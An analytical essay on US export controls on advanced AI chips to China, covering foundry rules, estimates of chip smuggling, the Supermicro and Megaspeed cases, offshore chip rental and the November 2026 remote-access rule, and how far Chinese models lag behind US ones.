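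Transistor count is a cruder proxy than processing performance, but a foundry can estimate it without trusting the customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the foundry's process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, 300 square millimetres of silicon reaches the limit of 30 billion. Splitting a design into several small dies doesn't lower the count, because it covers everything in the finished package.

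Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries could also temporarily avoid the presumption if the foundry reported on them to BIS. BIS (2026) extended their deadline to apply for full approval until the end of December 2026.

The rule's legal force was in doubt for most of that time because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The committee chairman believed that TSMC and other foundries were still complying, but in August 2026 he asked BIS to confirm that they were required to.

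BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also covers rented computing power, repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor covered by the temporary route, and its effect depends on where they or their parent companies are based. Part of the burden will fall on firms that have done nothing wrong. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that foundries had used approved packagers as a fast track for designers in third countries. Restricting this fast track is meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies, but it is also affecting Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

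## Smuggling of controlled chips

Nvidia's redesigned chips were legal, so its accounts show how many it sold. The accounts also include smuggled chips, but as sales to customers in other countries. Anyone estimating how many smuggled chips reached China has to start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and guess at the rest.

The most thorough estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the range would run from about a fifth to more than half. These figures cover only chips that are physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent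 in other countries.

### Counting from both ends

Smuggled chips leave the legitimate market and are then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI estimated the volume at each stage separately. The same chips pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI listed the smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 that gave quantities. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of that. The other ten range from a college student's six chips to a consignment of about 10,000. Epoch AI then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

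For its resale-based estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and even talk to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 a month later. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding about a fifth for chips that companies bring in without a dealer, Epoch AI reached a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

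Epoch AI combined the two estimates by running a simulation many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain number, and averaging the two results with more weight on the diversion estimate. The averaged range is narrower than either original range. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but they are probably partly related, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and both sets depend on what reporters managed to find. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

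### How much smuggling comes to light

Epoch AI's range is wide mostly because of one assumption, the share of smuggling that is detected. Its middle value for that share is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60. Nobody has measured the share for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expected chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender tends to reveal earlier shipments too.

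The diversion estimate depends on the assumed share of chips that reached China. Epoch AI assumed that share was between half and all of the Supermicro chips allegedly diverted, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. A simplified calculation that takes the midpoints of these ranges, adds the smaller cases and deducts a fifth for inaccurate reporting gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling.

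| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

This is close to Epoch AI's own diversion range, even though the only thing that changes from row to row is the detection rate.

The method can also make better policing look like more smuggling. At a fixed detection rate of 25 per cent, every 1,000 smuggled chips that investigators find add 4,000 to the estimated total. New cases show that large schemes can stay hidden for a long time, though they don't prove that the detection rate is low. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), the owner of a Californian technology company faces charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names him as Greg Lui and dates the alleged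 shipments to 2023 and 2024. Officers arrested him in October 2026, and Epoch AI's list, published in April, includes neither him nor his company.

### Do the other estimates confirm it?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known earlier estimate. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to H100-equivalents:

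| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

*Medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The ChinaTalk total includes the CNAS figure for 2024.*

The estimates are closer when they count chips rather than computing power. Epoch AI's totals here are higher mainly because it thinks the smugglers moved more powerful chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and by its figures a Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

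The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI adapted its resale model from CNAS, and all of them relied on much of the same journalism. CNAS made one check of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

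I wouldn't put much weight on any of the medians.

### Supermicro: one guilty plea

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip limits. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

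The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that a company bought more servers than it could have stored or used and passed most of them to China through brokers. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment accuses him of misleading a Commerce Department officer during an inspection of servers that had already gone to China. His plea establishes his own guilt, but not how many chips arrived or what the others did. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges.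 His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

Taiwan has also indicted nine people, in August 2026, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica.

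### Megaspeed: missing chips and no charges

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It mainly rents out chips, which is a separate issue from smuggling. It is suspected of smuggling because Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, about 50,000, may be in China, but they could also be in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled starts at zero.

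According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

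Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to buy American technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The government cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore is still investigating, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

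Singapore has also charged five people in a separate case involving servers that may have contained controlled chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the fifth, a company director, faces 41 charges over 917 servers.

| Case | Allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of technology diverted | One guilty plea; Liaw's trial due in March 2027 |
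| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips missing | On the Entity List; no charges reported by 11 November |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers smuggled | Arrested and indicted |
| Singapore servers | Fraud involving 917 servers | Five people charged |

Courts have therefore confirmed very little of the volume in Epoch AI's list. One of the few firm figures is for the company Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

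### Why the sale is a weak place to check

AI chips are worth a great deal for their size. CNAS cites one reported order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is only 300 servers. A buyer can run a useful business with far fewer, so smugglers can also make money from small consignments.

For most of this period, a seller also needed no licence to ship controlled chips to an ordinary customer in Singapore or Malaysia. The illegal step came later, when someone moved the chips to China, and American officers could not inspect a foreign warehouse without the host government's help. Smuggling can even start with a sale inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the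 US leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

CNAS proposed in 2025 that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. It also suggested software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Without such records, investigators have to reconstruct a chip's route from the files of the companies that sold it.

Those companies also do most of the screening, and they lose a sale whenever they refuse a customer. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter, the company's top lawyer, told the committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also said Nvidia had blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's network since November, but might not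 have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If Nvidia didn't tell them, the blocked companies could still buy from these distributors.

Even the date of the Megaspeed block is disputed. The joint statement gives June 2025, but Teter said he ordered it in October. If he is right, Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed for four months after BIS agents inspected it.

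Lawmakers from both parties concluded that nobody at Nvidia was really in charge of export compliance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Nvidia says it has a team working to keep its technology from bad actors and is adding new safeguards. Jensen Huang initially saw no evidence of chips being diverted to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Queried by Sen. Warren Over Export Control Compliance* (2026). But by December he had acknowledged that some had been, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter briefs House lawmakers on export control compliance* (2026).

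### Does smuggling pay?

When CNAS wrote its report, BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement, out of a total budget of $191 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The alleged Supermicro shipments cost about $31,000 a chip. At that price, the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 would have cost nearly $9 billion, about 160 times the enforcement budget.

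If an investigator costs $250,000 a year including travel and support, which is a guess, that $55 million budget pays for only 220 investigators. They also have to enforce every other American export control, including those on Russia.

An agency can be much smaller than the trade it polices if its penalties are large enough. The choice formula from earlier gives a rough test. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If we treat everyone in the scheme as one firm, the markup at 1.5 times is $255 million, which the firm would give up by complying. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $1.02 billion. Ignoring the cost of the smuggling itself, the scheme is profitable on average if the chance of that fine is below 25 per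 cent. At double the manufacturer's price, the break-even chance is 50 per cent.

Epoch AI's middle estimate of the detection rate is also 25 per cent, so the expected fine would equal the markup if all detected smuggling led to the maximum penalty. But Epoch AI counts a newspaper investigation as detection, and many of those end without a fine. If half of the detected smuggling led to the maximum penalty, the expected fine would be about $128 million, half of the markup. Companies outside the United States may never pay a fine.

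The trade-off is different for the individuals involved. A contractor probably gets only a small part of the markup but would serve any prison sentence himself. In Lui's case, the sentence could be as long as 20 years, according to Uko (2026), *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Charging individuals may therefore deter more smuggling than fining companies, at least among people whom American courts can reach. According to the joint statement, there have been seventeen defendants in six investigations under the current administration.

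More money for BIS would probably also help, because investigators find smuggling when they look for it. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the agency's budget to $313 million. It argued that extra enforcement would pay for itself, because several known cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

Smuggling also makes chips more expensive. At 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, a fixed budget buys a third to a half fewer chips. This is the best argument for the controls as they stand, but the markup varies. A September 2024 *Financial Times* report cited by CNAS found that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

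The reward for smuggling also depends on what buyers can get legally. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, while the US government was blocking sales of the H20. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when the government lifted the block, although China then restricted H20 imports itself. Legal sales of the much stronger H200 could take more business from smugglers, but they also give China the computing power that the ban was meant to deny it. CyberScoop noted that on the day President Trump announced he would allow those sales, federal prosecutors were arguing that China's access to the same chips would undermine national security.

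## Renting chips abroad and buying through subsidiaries

A Chinese developer can use chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. It can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and copy the weights back to Beijing. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so officials who check where chips go will find nothing wrong.

The developer can do this in two ways, which American law has treated differently. It can rent computing power from a foreign data-centre company, and BIS did not restrict such rentals until November 2026. Or it can set up a foreign subsidiary to buy the chips. BIS has required a licence for sales to such subsidiaries since November 2023, but for about a year exporters could not be sure that the requirement still applied.

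### How renting stayed legal

BIS concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also took the view that a foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner didn't download it. These opinions predated the chip controls that began in October 2022, so the controls had a gap from the start.

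BIS noticed fairly early that Chinese firms might rent cloud computing to get round its chip limits. When it tightened those limits in October 2023, it asked the public how to deal with the problem. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have shrunk the rental market by capping the computing power that most countries could import, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

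Renting chips to Chinese companies became a large business. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over missing chips, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI firms. He argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons.

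A rented chip is easier to take back than a smuggled one. The data-centre company holds the hardware and can cut the customer off, and Washington can put pressure on that company by threatening its supply of new chips. Losing access affects the customer's ability to train its next model and serve users, but neither the company nor Washington can take back the weights of a model the customer has already trained and copied home.

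### Buying through a subsidiary

Under the November 2023 requirement, an exporter needs a licence to sell controlled chips to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located in another country. The requirement would apply to sales to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not to sales to a Malaysian-owned data centre whose only customer was Chinese.

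The Diffusion Rule then made this requirement hard to interpret. It moved the headquarters test for the upper of BIS's two performance bands, which covers the most powerful chips, into another section of the regulations as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. The test for the lower band stayed where it was. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the test still applied to the upper band, though it clearly still applied to the lower one.

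On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the headquarters test still applied to the upper band. BIS reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's *new* requirements, and the headquarters test dated from 2023.

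Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. BIS held that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). But The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that some officials worried that Chinese companies had legally bought servers with Nvidia's most advanced chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to The Edge Singapore, the concern was about server makers, because Nvidia and AMD face separate controls on their own sales to Chinese customers anywhere. Nvidia dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as though it did not exist.

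BIS seems to have the better legal argument, since a requirement from 2023 was not new in 2025. But BIS took a year to make it publicly, and sellers had an excuse to read the announcement more generously. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had "until further notice". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours stricter controls, took this as a sign that American firms had made unlicensed sales. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) also points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, though a boom in data-centre construction could cause that without any orders from Chinese subsidiaries.

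Nobody has published a count of these exports, but one anonymous chip-industry source told Reuters that they ran to hundreds of thousands of chips during that year, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). If that guess is right, the subsidiaries may have bought about as much computing power as the smugglers moved. At two and a half H100-equivalents each, 200,000 Blackwell chips would amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling is 660,000.

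The dispute also matters to the sellers, who broke the law if BIS is right, though many of them found a legal way around it if the critics are right. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners and to consider voluntarily disclosing past breaches.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules to build it. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The article adds that Moonshot did not respond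 to a request for comment.

If Moonshot bought GB300 servers without a licence, somebody broke the rules, because BIS barred those sales to Chinese companies wherever those companies were located. If it rented GB300s from a Thai company, it probably did nothing illegal under the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014. Kratsios hedged his claim with the word "likely" and did not say how much of K3's training took place in Thailand. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which would have reduced the computing power it needed.

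So K3 is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer could get access to the chips the controls were meant to deny it, but poor evidence of how many it had. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions that month because demand had surged and it was short of computing power.

In early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to more Nvidia chips through European "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Hess (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not prevent these companies from selling to Chinese customers. A few days later, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where the chips should not have been. Moonshot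 disputes the documents, according to Stan (2026) in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

### What the November 2026 rule does

The rule that took effect on 19 November shifts the focus of enforcement from the chip's buyer to the data centre's customers. It requires a licence to export a chip, or to transfer it abroad, if the seller knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies. It does not treat every rental as an export. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS will review applications case by case.

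The rule also covers chips already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought chips in 2025 to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. According to Morrison Foerster, that change of use can itself require a licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs new chips every year more than one that has finished buying. Ninety days is also long enough for a developer with 10,000 rented H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, to perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

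BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shopping sites and social media show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption spares Chinese retailers and video apps with foreign users. But chips that rank videos can also train language models, and a company such as ByteDance, which created TikTok, does both. The data-centre operator would have to find out what its customer was running or take the customer's word for it, much as TSMC had to trust its customers' descriptions of their chips.

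A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A seller needs a licence even if it has no reason to suspect a Chinese customer, so the requirement also covers cases in which the seller has been deceived. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this country licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. The American company still has to observe the 12 million TPP limit on what it provides to Chinese customers.

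Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. That makes it hard to judge whether they are the riskiest places or only the ones where the known cases happened. Moonshot's interest in Europe suggests that customers can look outside the five. The limit on Chinese customers applies in Europe too, but there the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows.

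### How much computing fits under the limit

The limit of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic each performs about 990 trillion operations per second, which makes 7.5 × 10¹⁷ for the whole group. At 40 per cent of that speed, the group performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and there are about 31.5 million seconds in a year:

3 × 10¹⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer could roughly double that total by training in 8-bit arithmetic, because the H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

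A Chinese company could do useful work with 760 chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 of them. But a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years in 16-bit arithmetic, so the limit rules out training a frontier model from scratch at a single site.

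The limit is lower for newer chips. TPP is based on whichever type of arithmetic gives the highest score. For the B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, which puts its TPP at up to about 60,000 and the limit at around 200 chips. The 32 servers in Moonshot's disputed deal would have held 256 chips at the usual eight per server, so a contract of that size with a data centre outside China would now need a licence.

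The limit favours running models over training them in two ways. First, like the earlier chip limits, it ignores memory bandwidth, which helps a model write its answers faster. An operator that installed H200s instead of H100s could provide 43 per cent more bandwidth at the same TPP. Second, the limit ignores how long the chips are used. A developer that wanted ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time would need a licence, although it would perform no more operations in total. Using many chips for a short time suits a training run, whereas a company serving users typically needs a steady supply all year.

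### Does the limit apply to each customer or each data centre?

Suppose ten Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. None exceeds the limit alone, but together they have 5,000 chips, more than six times the limit.

BIS says the new control covers data centres that provide significant computing power to "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, which sounds like a limit for each customer. But a few lines later it uses "companies" instead. Outside summaries differ in the same way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) uses "a company", and Wiley's lawyers also use the singular. Morrison Foerster use the plural and describe the limit as applying at a single data centre or across linked ones.

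Data centres are linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition stops an operator from dividing one large facility into several small ones on paper. The table below shows how many H100s Chinese customers could rent without a licence under each reading.

| Arrangement | If the limit is per data centre | If the limit is per customer |
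|---|---|---|
| One customer, one data centre | 760 | 760 |
| Ten customers, one data centre | 760 between them | 7,600 |
| One customer, ten linked data centres | 760 | 760 |
| One customer, ten unlinked data centres | 7,600 | 7,600 |

The limit could reasonably be read as applying per customer or per data centre. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models, and a large training run needs many chips under one customer's control, which favours a limit per customer. But a developer could get around that limit by renting through ten subsidiaries or friendly companies and pooling the results. A limit per data centre does not depend on knowing which customers are working together. It is also safer for an operator to assume the limit is per data centre, because an operator that wrongly counts per customer could be far over the limit without realising it. Morrison Foerster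 suggest that companies raise the question in their comments to BIS, so the final rule may answer it.

The last row of the table is a problem on both readings, because neither adds up what one customer rents from unconnected data centres. Ten sites with 760 H100s each could together perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Using them for a single training run would be difficult, and the necessary connections might make the sites count as linked. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the model independently. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run their models overseas.

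### Can BIS enforce it?

Companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep a 51 per cent share for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia then warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that money would have rented about 1,900 chips for three years, well over the limit.

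By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this is due to companies being cautious. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. This presumably also delays servers for customers in those countries who have no connection to China.

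These reactions show that the rule can stop companies that sign contracts in their own names and expect to keep buying from Nvidia. Customers that hide their identity are harder to stop. Officials can find a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, but to learn who is using it they need the operator's contracts, payment records and network logs. The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller does not make a large deal legal, and BIS has made data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries responsible for checking whether customers have Chinese owners. But an operator with unused servers has a financial reason not to check a well-funded Singaporean start-up too closely.

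BIS also needs help from the governments of countries where it has no authority to search. It has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under US export rules. According to EconoTimes, Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using their ties to the country to get round other countries' laws. The ministries said they were consulting the affected firms, but did not promise to inspect data centres for the US.

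BIS may also not fully support the rule. It said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". If he is right, the officials who must investigate data centres and decide on licences work for a department that did not want the rule. The case-by-case review gives them a lot of discretion.

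Even strict enforcement would leave a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export for BIS to license. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would deal with this by giving BIS power over remote access, wherever the chips are.

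## What the chip controls achieved and what they cost

Chinese developers have obtained American computing power through redesigned chips, smuggling and foreign data centres, but this doesn't prove that the controls failed. A country that obtains a million chips despite the controls might have bought five million without them. A fair assessment compares the AI industry China has with the one it would have had if it could buy chips freely. For the controls to be worthwhile, that difference has to justify the burden they place on everyone else.

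### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to the October 2026 result in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

China's share is smaller when computing power is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. This count leaves out smuggled chips, which would bring the Chinese share to roughly 8 per cent if Epoch AI's median estimate of them, about 3 per cent of the world total, were added.

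Neither method counts rented chips toward China's total. If a chip in Malaysia serves a Beijing developer, the first method counts it as Malaysian and the second assigns it to the data-centre company. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, instead compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Its starting ratio is about six to one.

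The controls didn't necessarily cause this large gap. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they would have spent heavily on chips even without the controls.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. These statements should be discounted somewhat, because a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model. Moonshot's decision to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026 is better evidence of a shortage, because it cost the company money.

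### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the lag in 2026 run from about six weeks to eight months, largely because they measure different things.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months |
| DeepSeek's own selection of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
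| UK government's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| US government's tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam. In its statistical model, the chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

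chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models' results on 16 sets of tests to give each model a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models only two months old. DeepSeek's results differ most from CAISI's on tests that a developer can't practise for. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so it isn't neutral, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

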